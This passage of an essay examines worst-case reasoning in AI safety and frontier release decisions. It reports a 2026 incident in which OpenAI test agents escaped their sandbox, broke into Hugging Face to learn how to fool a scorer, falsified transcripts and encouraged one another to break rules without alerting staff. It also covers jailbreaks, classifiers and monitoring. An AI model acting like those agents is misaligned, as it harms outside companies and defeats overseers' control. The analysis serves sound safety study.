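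This differs from general pessimism because Yudkowsky tries to remove the need to estimate how likely rapid improvement is, rather than raising the estimate. That works only if a suitable design exists and is practical to build. His second dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, accepts that a secure version of a novel system takes at least two years longer to build, or 50 per cent longer if that is less. If a product holds no money or valuable data and cannot injure anyone, he thinks fixing bugs as they appear is probably a better use of resources.

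A commenter on *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* who had worked in fraud prevention wrote that companies tolerate a certain amount of fraud every year because it would have to be about 100 times worse to ruin them. Schneier's complaint that worst-case thinkers ignore the cost of precautions is persuasive in such cases. It is less persuasive when the first serious failure could ruin the company, since there would be no earlier, smaller losses to learn from.

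### Six reasons for assuming the worst

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thought that researchers were confusing several arguments for assuming the worst. Shlegeris (2021) separated six of these arguments in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, after noticing that he had mixed up two himself. The table gives evidence that would defeat each argument, based partly on how he would answer someone who called a scenario far-fetched.

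| Reason for assuming the worst | Evidence that would defeat it |
|---|---|
| Something is optimising against you | Nothing selects for harmful actions, or they are too hard for the opponent to find |
| Most of the possibilities are bad | A better estimate shows that bad ones are rare |
| A solution to the hard case covers easier ones | The hard case has no affordable solution, or its solution does not suit the easier cases |
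| Effort matters most in bad worlds | Failure there is nearly certain, so effort would do more in better worlds |
| Many small failures add up | The failures are rarer than assumed, or overlap so much that the total stays small |
| Planners are usually too optimistic | The planners' past forecasts for similar work were accurate |

Mary Phuong, who discussed the post with him, proposed asking separately when planners should expect things to go badly and when they should focus on cases where they do. Planners have reason to expect trouble if they face an opponent, if a large share of the possible outcomes are bad, or if there is a record of excessive optimism. The other three arguments are about where to direct effort. A researcher can therefore prepare for a scenario she considers unlikely, and her preparations are not evidence that it will happen.

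Cryptographers plan for the worst case by assuming that an eavesdropper reads every message, even though they know that usually nobody is listening. A code that works against a constant eavesdropper also works against an occasional one, and if no such code exists, they learn that they must protect the messages in some other way. Similarly, AI researchers design some methods on the assumption that nobody can interpret what happens inside a model, so that the methods will not depend on progress in interpreting models.

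The cryptographer's argument holds only if the hard case includes everything that matters in the easier ones. Britain's influenza plans did not meet this condition when Covid-19 arrived, because they left out large-scale contact tracing. A worst case can also be too hard to solve. For example, no learning method can guarantee accurate predictions if there is no limit on how later examples may differ from its training examples.

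The argument about where effort matters most depends on how the chance of success responds to effort. Yudkowsky and Shlegeris both assume that progress multiplies the odds of success, which produces an S-shaped (logistic) curve. For example, a piece of work might make the odds five times better.

| Chance of success before | Chance after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 0.0005% | 0.0004 |
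| 1% | 4.8% | 3.8 |
| 15% | 47% | 32 |
| 50% | 83% | 33 |
| 99% | 99.8% | 0.8 |

Someone who thinks success is very likely should therefore prepare for a world worse than expected, where the odds of success are closer to even, while someone who expects failure should look for a world better than expected. Both should also consider what other people are working on, because a fivefold improvement is harder to achieve where many have already tried.

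To illustrate how small risks add up, Shlegeris imagines a terrorist joining the workers who label an AI system's training data. He considers this unlikely but thinks there may be 100 equally plausible scenarios. If each had a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening and they were independent, the chance of at least one happening would be about 9.5 per cent. Evidence that planners are too optimistic could justify raising every estimate, but a planner who has already done this should not raise them again for the same reason.

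### One open route or one bad model

Shlegeris had confused two arguments, one about a model that is already hostile and the other about the training that might produce one. A hostile model will look for any route past its developer's defences, so closing most of the routes achieves little. Training adjusts a model step by step to improve its score, not to make it hostile, so if hostile models are possible but very rare, training will probably not produce one. The risk that it will therefore depends on how common hostile models are, not on whether one could exist.

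Suppose that one option in 1,000 is bad. A random choice picks it 0.1 per cent of the time, but an opponent able to check every option will find it. If a share $f$ of the options is bad and a search examines $k$ of them at random, the chance that it finds at least one bad option is

$$1-(1-f)^k.$$

The table shows what happens if a developer removes nine bad options in ten.

| Options examined | 1 in 1,000 is bad | 1 in 10,000 is bad |
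|---|---|---|
| 1 (a random choice) | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |
| 100,000 | almost 100% | over 99.9% |

The improvement makes the developer ten times safer from chance failures, but it only makes an opponent's search for a failure take ten times as long. That delay helps if the opponent is slow or somebody is watching, but not if the opponent can try options quickly and with little effort.

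The same difference affects where a developer should spend money. If training produces a hostile model one time in 1,000, and such a model always finds a way through, the risk is 0.1 per cent. Closing nine of ten routes leaves the risk at 0.1 per cent, because the model uses the tenth. Making hostile models ten times rarer cuts the risk to 0.01 per cent.

Shlegeris's contrast becomes less clear if a developer repeatedly uses a flawed test to select models, because the selection can favour hostile models without anyone intending it. Suppose that the developer discards every model that fails and trains another, and that hostile models always pass because they behave well when tested. If 0.1 per cent of the models trained are hostile, and only one acceptable model in 100 passes, about 9 per cent of the models that pass will be hostile.

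### Is machine learning like computer security?

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 5 per cent, rejected the comparison with computer security in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023). He pointed out that researchers can often swap neighbouring layers of a model, or join parts of different models, with little damage. Doing the same with the steps of an encryption algorithm would usually ruin it or make it insecure. Larger models also tend to be more robust, whereas larger programs usually have more weaknesses.

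These examples are good evidence that models tolerate ordinary disturbances, but weaker evidence that they withstand deliberate attacks. Pope accepts that users can find inputs that make a chatbot break its rules.

Pope's main argument is that attackers adapt to defeat a defence, but the training process does not adapt to defeat a training method. A defence that stops 99 per cent of new attacks will therefore soon stop almost none, while a training method that gives a model acceptable values 99 per cent of the time will stay that reliable. Pope considers such a method close to a full solution. He concedes that a badly misaligned model, meaning one with aims its developers did not intend, would itself be an opponent, but says this doesn't make the work of preventing such models adversarial. He and Shlegeris largely agree on this point.

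They would still need to decide whether 99 per cent is enough. If developers used the method on 100 models and the results were independent, the chance of at least one failure would be 63 per cent. Navaie argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) that even a 0.1 per cent risk of failure could hide a catastrophe, so researchers should try to limit the worst outcome rather than improve the average one. He compares this with aviation, where designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, but he does not propose that figure for AI because researchers lack the data to measure anything similar. He accepts that no finite set of tests can prove a general-purpose system safe, which makes his standard hard to meet and leaves regulators to decide how much remaining risk to allow.

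Another reply is that training can find gaps even with no hostile party involved. It selects whatever scores well, so if cheating raises the score and nobody notices, training will favour cheating. Yudkowsky's first dialogue anticipates this, arguing that optimisation matters more than having an adversary. It imagines a program with about $10^{2,400}$ possible inputs, of which $10^{100}$ make it misbehave. Random inputs would in practice never hit one of these, but any process that favours misbehaviour might.

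Pope would answer that developers can correct the scoring. He also thinks a model need not withstand every harmful input if it tries to avoid them, just as a decent person avoids situations that might lead them to do wrong. In 2023 he could point out that ChatGPT did not steer ordinary conversations towards breaking its own rules. Yudkowsky had offered little experimental evidence for his own view. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a similar complaint about Yudkowsky's later book with Nate Soares, which they say relies on vague theory and parables.

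### The break-in at Hugging Face

Better evidence came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran tens of thousands of agents, which are AI models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. About 700 agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

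In August, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident. It had also invited two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood to investigate. Their findings appear in Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Together, the two reports show that several assumptions behind the test were wrong.

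| Assumption | What happened |
|---|---|
| The agents could not reach the open internet | Some reached it from 8 July |
| Each agent worked alone | About 1,200 exchanged over 70,000 messages and files |
| Every task had a solution | Some were impossible by accident, and agents given these usually started the cheating |
| Staff would recognise a serious problem in time | OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in on 20 July, a week after it ended |

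Between 11 and 13 July, the agents got into parts of Hugging Face's live systems, obtained some internal data and copied four private code repositories. They also attacked one other service. OpenAI says its own customers' data was not affected.

OpenAI had received warnings. Agents in training had begun leaving one another messages in May. On 27 June an alert led staff to unusual activity in a test, but those on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July the company discovered that agents had taken control of an internal service, so it closed the gaps it had found and resumed testing two days later. Agents got out through a different gap the next day. The repairs had stopped the known attacks, but security still depended on there being no others, which is the weakness Yudkowsky sees in ordinary paranoia.

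Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents carried out the Hugging Face attack mainly to understand how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The agents had worked out within hours how to produce the answer to any task, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never implemented such a check. People first assumed that the agents wanted to steal the answers. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* gave that explanation, and Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, says in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that she had expected it too.

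The investigators inferred these motives from what the agents wrote while working. They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, so much material that they relied on AI systems, which often made mistakes. OpenAI set the scope and could remove confidential information, though the investigators say the report discloses any removal important to their conclusions. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* still called the terms extremely restrictive. The finding about motive is the best available, but it covers only one week of activity.

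### Hostile aims or a search for gaps

The agents acted as opponents, although there is little sign that they wanted to harm anyone. OpenAI describes the attack as a by-product of trying to solve the test. Greenblatt (2026), summarising *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, says that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts that investigators examined, but these falsifications were small trials of ways to fool the scorer.

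A system that searches hard for gaps is therefore enough to justify planning containment as if it were an opponent. Suppose that each agent has a 1-in-10,000 chance of finding a way out, and that a company runs 30,000 of them. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 95 per cent, and if agents can share what they find, the others can follow. The incident fits the first of Shlegeris's six reasons. Evidence that nothing selects for harmful actions, or that the gaps are too hard to find, would defeat that reason, but neither was true in July.

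Pope can fairly point out that these agents had already finished training, so their behaviour does not show that training is an adversary. But OpenAI reports that its research model, which did most of the work in the attack, was trained while agents had unintended access to messages and the internet. If using that access earned higher scores, training would have reinforced it without any hostility. That would support the reply that training can favour behaviour that exploits gaps in its rules.

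The incident also counts against extending Pope's observation about ChatGPT to newer agents. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) had already found that models sometimes cheated on tests while aware that users would not want it. In July many agents recognised that attacking real companies was outside their task. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), one wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." Agents were giving one another reasons to break the rules rather than avoiding such reasons, and none of the 1,200 alerted OpenAI. At least one refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. The agents that never found the messages may not have had the opportunity to join, so they are poor evidence of restraint.

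A planner still needs to know what the agents want, because their aims influence which targets they attack. Someone who expected them to cause as much harm as possible might have guarded hospitals and power stations, and someone who expected them to steal answers would have hidden the answers better, but neither measure would have protected Hugging Face. Removing the impossible tasks would probably have removed much of the motive. But this motive was hard to predict, even for the people who later investigated it, so a barrier between agents and the internet should not depend on guessing it correctly.

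The agents were not perfect opponents, since they went to great lengths to evade a check that did not exist. Like the students who attacked badly guarded doors in the ARMOR experiments, they made mistakes that a defender might learn to predict. But students stay roughly as capable from one experiment to the next, while developers keep replacing their models with more capable ones, so data on this year's mistakes may not predict next year's well.

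Cotra personally thinks the incident went more than half of the way from earlier cheating to an AI takeover, and that within six months agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. A reader answered that "rogue agency" may be the wrong description for systems that were simply trying very hard to complete a task. The reader's description fits the evidence from July better, and Cotra's "half of the way" can't be checked because it has no scale. But her warning applies even to agents that aren't hostile. The agents in July put little effort into hiding from people because they thought a program would judge them, and agents that expect people to judge them may try to fool people instead.

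The incident is weaker evidence about models the public can use. The main model was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the company says the safeguards on its released products would have detected the attack. Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed this, because the investigators were not asked to assess its safeguards. METR wants AI companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers study the most serious ones, including what motivated the agents and how training produced those motives. If companies also recorded how many models and agents did not misbehave under similar conditions, researchers could begin to estimate how often training produces a model that acts this way, which Pope's argument depends on.

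## Three AI release decisions based on an upper estimate of danger

A developer that releases a model has to judge what people could do with it, including those who try hard to misuse it, as well as plan for what the model might do unprompted. Anthropic and OpenAI have judged potential misuse in roughly the same way since 2025. They estimate the most a model could do in an attacker's hands and compare that with a capability threshold they set earlier. They apply stronger safeguards unless they can rule out that the model reaches the threshold.

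Anthropic used this method for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. OpenAI used it that August for gpt-oss, an open-weight model, and a year later for GPT-6 Astra.

### Who has to prove what

Suppose a developer could measure dangerous ability on a single scale. Let $T$ be the threshold, $x$ the model's score in the developer's tests, and $m$ a margin for abilities that the tests missed or that attackers could add. A developer that waited for proof of danger would apply safeguards only when $x \ge T$. Under the cannot-rule-out standard, it applies them whenever

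$$x + m \ge T.$$

If the threshold is 100 and the margin is 20, neither rule requires extra safeguards for a model scoring 70, and both require them for a model scoring 105. For a model scoring 85, only the cannot-rule-out standard requires them. Nobody has shown whether that model is dangerous or safe, and under this standard the developer must add safeguards while that doubt remains.

Schneier complained that worst-case thinkers demand proof that a disaster is impossible. His complaint has less force here, because the developer only has to rule out one defined ability, and can still release the model with safeguards if it can't. The standard also resembles Cheney's rule, since both require action on a danger that nobody has established, but adding a filter to a chatbot does far less harm than going to war.

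The standard adds little protection if the margin is too small, but with too large a margin the developer can never rule anything out. Real developers weigh many tests together instead of using a single scale, so outsiders cannot easily see what margin they use. Stelling and colleagues recommend building safety margins into thresholds because dangerous abilities may appear unexpectedly. They also found that all 12 developers they assessed scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk they would accept.

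### Claude Opus 4: safeguards before the answer

According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a model reaches the relevant threshold if it can significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's policy required stronger safeguards for any model that reached the threshold or that the company had not yet shown to be sufficiently far below it.

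An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had been well below the threshold. Claude Opus 4 did clearly better on some weapons-related tests, and some of the outside specialists who tried to misuse it said it behaved differently from any model they had tested before. Anthropic was still studying the results when it released the model. It explained that determining whether a model has crossed a threshold takes longer when the model is close to it, so Anthropic applied the safeguards first and continued testing afterwards.

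The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, AI models that read users' questions and Claude's answers and block a narrow range of harmful information. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic did not try to block every individual fact, because the experts it consulted thought AI would contribute to such weapons mostly through repeated help over a long period.

Suppose an attacker needs 50 answers and the classifiers catch only one harmful question in five, independently each time. The chance of getting all 50 answers without being caught is $0.8^{50}$, or about 1 in 70,000. A "universal jailbreak", a way of writing prompts that reliably gets past the safeguards, would remove this protection because it would work for all 50 questions. Anthropic therefore concentrated on making universal jailbreaks hard to find, and paid outsiders to report any they discovered.

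The precaution imposed a fairly small burden. Anthropic had begun preparing it after Sonnet 3.7, expecting that the next model might need it. The classifiers used a moderate amount of extra computing and sometimes blocked legitimate questions, though vetted organisations could get exemptions. Anthropic said it might remove the safeguards if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

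The company still had to rule out the next level up, which would have required even stronger safeguards. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to define that level by the time it reached the current one, but *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, found no public definition in the policy of May 2025. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. That answers the charge that Anthropic broke a promise still in force, but outsiders still could not check whether the model was below a level with no public definition.

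Ruling out the next level soon became harder. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it warned that a clear rule-out "may soon be difficult or impossible under the current regime" (quoted in Zhang). If so, the standard will require the strongest safeguards for every new model, whether or not those safeguards are ready. The developer must then delay its models, find better tests or change the standard.

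### gpt-oss: playing the attacker

OpenAI could not protect gpt-oss with classifiers on its own servers, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without them. Before publishing the model, OpenAI therefore had to judge how dangerous it could become. Most developers had tested whether the released version of an open-weight model refused harmful requests, but such tests are little help in predicting what an attacker could do by retraining it.

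*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI played the role of an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build a model comparable to gpt-oss from scratch. OpenAI first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing requests, which barely affected its other abilities. It then trained the model further in biology and in cybersecurity, using the methods it applies to its own products.

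The researchers compared gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its High threshold. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The researchers also compared gpt-oss with other companies' open-weight models to see what its release would add to the abilities attackers already had access to.

| Tests | Compared with | Result for the retrained gpt-oss |
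|---|---|---|
| Four biology tests run by OpenAI | o3 | One point better on one test, worse on the other three |
| Four biology tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit | o3 | About the same on average |
| Four biology tests run by OpenAI | Other open-weight models | Similar to the best on two, better on two |
| Four biology tests run with SecureBio | DeepSeek R1 with web access | About 3 to 5 points better |
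| Hacking exercises for professionals | o3 | Worse |
| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | o3 | Both scored zero |

Cybersecurity training helped very little. The model mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional exercise to solve three quarters of them. An attacker working in private might manage that, but so many attempts on a live system would probably expose the attacker.

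The biology results were less comforting because the retrained model beat experts on written questions about biological threats, although it was still worse than them at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI had also tried to make the original model safer by roughly halving some of the biology data in its training, but the researchers found no clear effect when they compared it with a similar model trained without this reduction.

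*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities available to attackers but did not significantly advance them, and said that this finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. A later version of the abstract says instead that the results led the researchers to believe the "net new harm" was limited. This describes the evidence more narrowly, since test scores alone could not settle whether to release the model.

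### What METR questioned

Before the release, OpenAI asked METR and other outsiders to review its method. METR received an early draft of the paper and examples of the same training applied to another model, o4-mini. OpenAI would consider only suggestions it could carry out within 14 working days, and did not ask METR whether it should release the model. METR made 17 recommendations, six of which it called urgent, and OpenAI adopted nine of the 17.

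Several concerned a test called ProtocolQA, which asks models to find mistakes in laboratory procedures. It mattered because it was the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests on which o3 had not already beaten the experts' scores. OpenAI found that an earlier version of the test had overestimated models' performance, so it corrected the test and ran every model again. It also gave gpt-oss extra training in finding such mistakes, to make the imagined attacker's version of the model stronger.

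OpenAI made two other useful changes. It described the attacker's money and expertise more clearly, and it reported results for a version of the model that no longer refused requests but had no special training in biology or hacking. These results let readers tell how much of the improvement came from new ability. The company was less willing to add tests and ran only two of the six that METR recommended.

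OpenAI did not answer METR's most important question, which was what results would lead OpenAI to classify a model as High. OpenAI first replied that it used a "holistic process", and later said that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance. It did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. This weakens the comparison with o3, because scoring below o3 is reassuring only if OpenAI was right to place o3 below High.

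The review was also less independent than one by a public inspector. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI approved the text before publication. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to how the draft and the published paper differed on the criteria for High. METR says its conclusions did not change.

### Can one company find the worst case?

Anyone can improve an open-weight model after its release, so OpenAI's estimate is useful only if later attackers are unlikely to do much better. The company probably had better training methods than almost any attacker. It also tried several other ways of improving the model's hacking ability, and none added more than four percentage points. These are good reasons to think it had come close to the limit of the methods it tried.

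The results are weaker evidence about methods that were not tested. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited and their software fairly simple, and that restoring the biology material they had removed might have made the model more dangerous. OpenAI also had to make its estimate before the release, while attackers have years to use techniques that did not exist in August 2025.

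The number of attackers matters too. Suppose OpenAI's attempt was better than what 95 per cent of outside teams would achieve. If 50 such teams tried independently, the chance that at least one would do better than OpenAI is about 92 per cent. Few criminals have millions of dollars to spend on training, but the team that improves the model need not be malicious. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and publishes the result, which others could then misuse. OpenAI's assumptions excluded this scenario.

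The estimate is therefore closer to a British reasonable worst-case scenario than to a true maximum. It describes what a well-funded attacker could plausibly do soon after release. The estimate is useful, but developers should add a margin for later improvements rather than treat it as a limit.

Comparing gpt-oss with other open-weight models partly avoids the problem. If attackers can already download an equally dangerous model, releasing another adds little danger, even if someone improves both. OpenAI did not retrain its rivals' models in the same way, so it probably overestimated how far ahead its own model was.

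However, small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Suppose the threshold is 100, the best open-weight model scores 80, and each new release scores three points higher than the last. Each release adds little, but the seventh crosses the threshold. Wallace and colleagues recognise this danger and say developers should also consider a model's absolute level of risk.

On that measure, the case for releasing gpt-oss was stronger in cybersecurity, where it could not complete any of the simulated attacks without hints. In biology it performed about as well as o3 on the outside tests, and nobody outside OpenAI knew how close o3 was to the threshold.

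### GPT-6 Astra: from "cannot rule out" to "Critical"

OpenAI became more cautious about cybersecurity over the following year. In December 2025 it said it would plan as though new models could pose a High risk, and in February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) distinguishes High models, which could make existing routes to severe harm easier, from models at the higher Critical threshold, which could open entirely new routes.

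In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general aim. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, which was still in development.

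| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Announced that it had paused some training for two weeks, and kept its largest planned run on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Declared that Astra had reached the Critical threshold |
| 3 September | Began releasing Astra with restricted cyber functions |

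Anthropic had applied the cannot-rule-out standard at release. OpenAI had to apply it earlier, because a model that can break into well-protected systems may be dangerous while its developer is still testing it. The pause in training also followed the Hugging Face incident, which did not involve Astra.

The evidence that Astra could be dangerous soon became much stronger. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model got a perfect score on a test of exploiting known flaws. The company worried that Astra might have seen some of these flaws in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate tests led by experts, it found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks.

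A positive result like this can settle whether a model is dangerous, which a negative result can't. Zhang quotes the computer scientist David Krueger, who told a Canadian parliamentary committee that today's tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". When deciding whether to release gpt-oss, OpenAI had to rely on failed attempts to make the model dangerous. It had direct evidence that Astra was dangerous, so the decision to release that model depended on the safeguards.

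OpenAI planned for two threats, a malicious user and a model that takes harmful actions nobody asked for. To counter malicious users, it trained Astra to refuse dangerous requests, added classifiers, and set stricter limits for users who seemed risky. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better* explains that the public version can check code for security flaws, but refuses more advanced tasks such as writing a program to demonstrate an attack. OpenAI gave a small group of testers access to the more advanced functions, and planned to extend that access to other people who defend computer systems.

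In tests of attempts to bypass its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 59 per cent for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But a determined user can try again, and if each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 59 per cent of the time. The other safeguards therefore have to catch what the model fails to refuse, for instance by detecting repeated attempts from the same account.

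OpenAI built a test for the second threat, based on the Hugging Face incident. It gave models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the systems around them. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did. That is encouraging, although a model may behave differently if it detects the test. OpenAI also monitors Astra's reasoning and actions, and can stop it automatically.

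### What each mistake would cost

A developer can err by restricting a harmless model or by releasing a dangerous one with too little protection. The consequences of these errors differed between the three models.

| Model | If the developer is too cautious | If it is not cautious enough |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Filters block legitimate questions and use extra computing | Novices get help with weapons until Anthropic improves the filters |
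| gpt-oss | People go without a model they could run and modify themselves | Attackers keep the model permanently |
| GPT-6 Astra | Defenders find and repair flaws more slowly | Attackers break into important systems before OpenAI stops them |

Whether a developer can correct a mistake greatly affects how probable danger must be to justify the cost of protection. Suppose that a dangerous model without enough protection would cause 10 billion of expected harm a year, and that preventing this would cost the developer 100 million. A developer that controls access might notice the mistake and correct it after three months, when the expected harm has reached 2.5 billion. The developer of an open-weight model cannot correct it, so the harm might continue for two years, until equally dangerous models were available elsewhere, and reach 20 billion. The break-even probability that the model is dangerous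 is therefore 4 per cent for the first developer and 0.5 per cent for the second.

Too much caution with Astra could also make people less safe, because the people defending a hospital's computers need the same skills as attackers to find weaknesses first. OpenAI accepted that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including security work. Restricting the most advanced functions to selected defenders is a sensible compromise, if OpenAI can tell who they are and does not leave out small organisations that need the help.

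The precautions also took up OpenAI's time and computing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing as the activity it covers. Unlike a single delay, this substantial demand continues every day.

Some evidence suggests that developers in 2025 were more cautious about biology than they needed to be. In a randomised trial published in 2026, 5.2 per cent of novices with help from AI completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without it. The result suggests that a model can score higher than experts on written tests without being able to teach a beginner to do the laboratory work.

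The trial does not show that the safeguards were a mistake. So few people finished in either group that it could have missed a real benefit, even a large relative one. It tested novices, so it reveals little about people who already have laboratory skills. It used AI models from mid-2025, so it is relevant to Claude Opus 4 and gpt-oss but a poor guide to the models of late 2026. Anthropic also did not have the result in May 2025, when it had to choose between a modest but certain burden and a small chance of a disaster.

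### Promises to pause

A threshold protects people only if the developer stops when its safeguards are inadequate. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). It would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors.

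A reasonable argument for this change is that if a careful company stops and a careless one continues, the most capable model may end up with the company that protects it least. But in a close race no company has a significant lead, so if every company adopted the same condition, none would have to pause, even if all lacked adequate safeguards and would have preferred to stop together.

Companies have sometimes been more cautious than their promises require. OpenAI paused training in August 2026 and again after 20 September, when a model in training got past a network restriction and reached the internet. OpenAI said the second pause, which covered training and testing of its most capable models, lasted 11 days. It has since built a control that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

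OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) explains that the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its tasks. This decision was about the model's behavior, whereas the three earlier ones were mainly about capabilities. A threshold for cyber ability would not have distinguished GPT-6.1 Astra from GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released at the Critical level.

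OpenAI had moved on to the next version by 17 November, the date of its safety report *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The delay therefore seems to have been fairly short, and it shows that a company can withhold a model without abandoning the line of work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published a day later, cites GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model that needed more time to meet the company's standards.

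### Safety cases before training

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed going further. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any large run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model is rewarded for good results. Ideally, these documents would be safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Regulators and companies already use safety cases in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

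This would move the burden of proof again. Under the cannot-rule-out standard, a developer must either show that a model is below a threshold or add safeguards. With a safety case, the developer must also show that the safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI would require this before the model is finished.

Stelling and colleagues describe three arguments a developer can make in an AI safety case: that the model is unable to do serious harm, that safeguards would stop it, and that it is unlikely to try. OpenAI relied mainly on inability when it released gpt-oss. Anthropic relied on safeguards for Claude Opus 4, and ruled out the next level by arguing that the model wasn't capable enough to reach it. OpenAI could no longer argue inability for Astra, so it relied on safeguards and evidence of good behaviour. As models improve, developers will have to depend more on these last two arguments, which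 are harder to test because users and models can both look for ways around a safeguard.

The proposed guidelines would require records that agents cannot alter, checks on whether a model recognises that it is in a test, and repeated attempts to break out of the training environment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the run. If staff did not respond to a serious alert in time, training would stop automatically.

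Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks did not make clear who had the final say, a weakness the vetoes would address. The vetoes would work better if some of the reviewers came from outside. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 50% chance of noticing a serious flaw. All three will miss it one time in eight if their judgements are independent, but they may all miss it nearly half the time if they share the same assumptions and the same interest in finishing the run.

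OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits it cannot yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft. Researchers at Anthropic, who have sketched their own safety cases, think a mathematical guarantee is probably impossible. They suggest aiming for a clear argument that others can check, ideally one that puts an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. The September guidelines covered only training, but by November OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from research to use by its staff, and again before public release.

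A company still sets these rules for itself and can change them. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, wrote that OpenAI wanted Congress to pass mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. Such a law could remove the excuse that a rival will not pause, at least among American companies.

By 1 December 2026, OpenAI had proposed common standards requiring every developer to prove its safeguards were adequate before a model passed a set limit. Its leaders said the company had paused training without knowing whether other companies were applying comparable standards, and that the pause had weakened its competitive position. Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for its new models by six weeks and said the delay was unrelated to any safety incident.

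The proposal did not specify who would enforce the limits. It would base them partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that companies' scores are hard to compare and do not reflect the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step. Outsiders also cannot verify the scores OpenAI has published, because it calculated them with its own internal code. A regulator would need a test it could run itself. Otherwise, a developer could appear to stay below the limit by changing how it measures.

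## Putting probabilities and costs on AI catastrophes under the EU code of practice

A company that signs the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agrees to identify the systemic risks of its most advanced models, meaning risks of very large-scale harm, and to work out how each harm could happen. It then estimates how probable and how severe each harm would be, and decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin. Comparing a model's abilities with a capability threshold does not require a developer to estimate how much harm the model will do.

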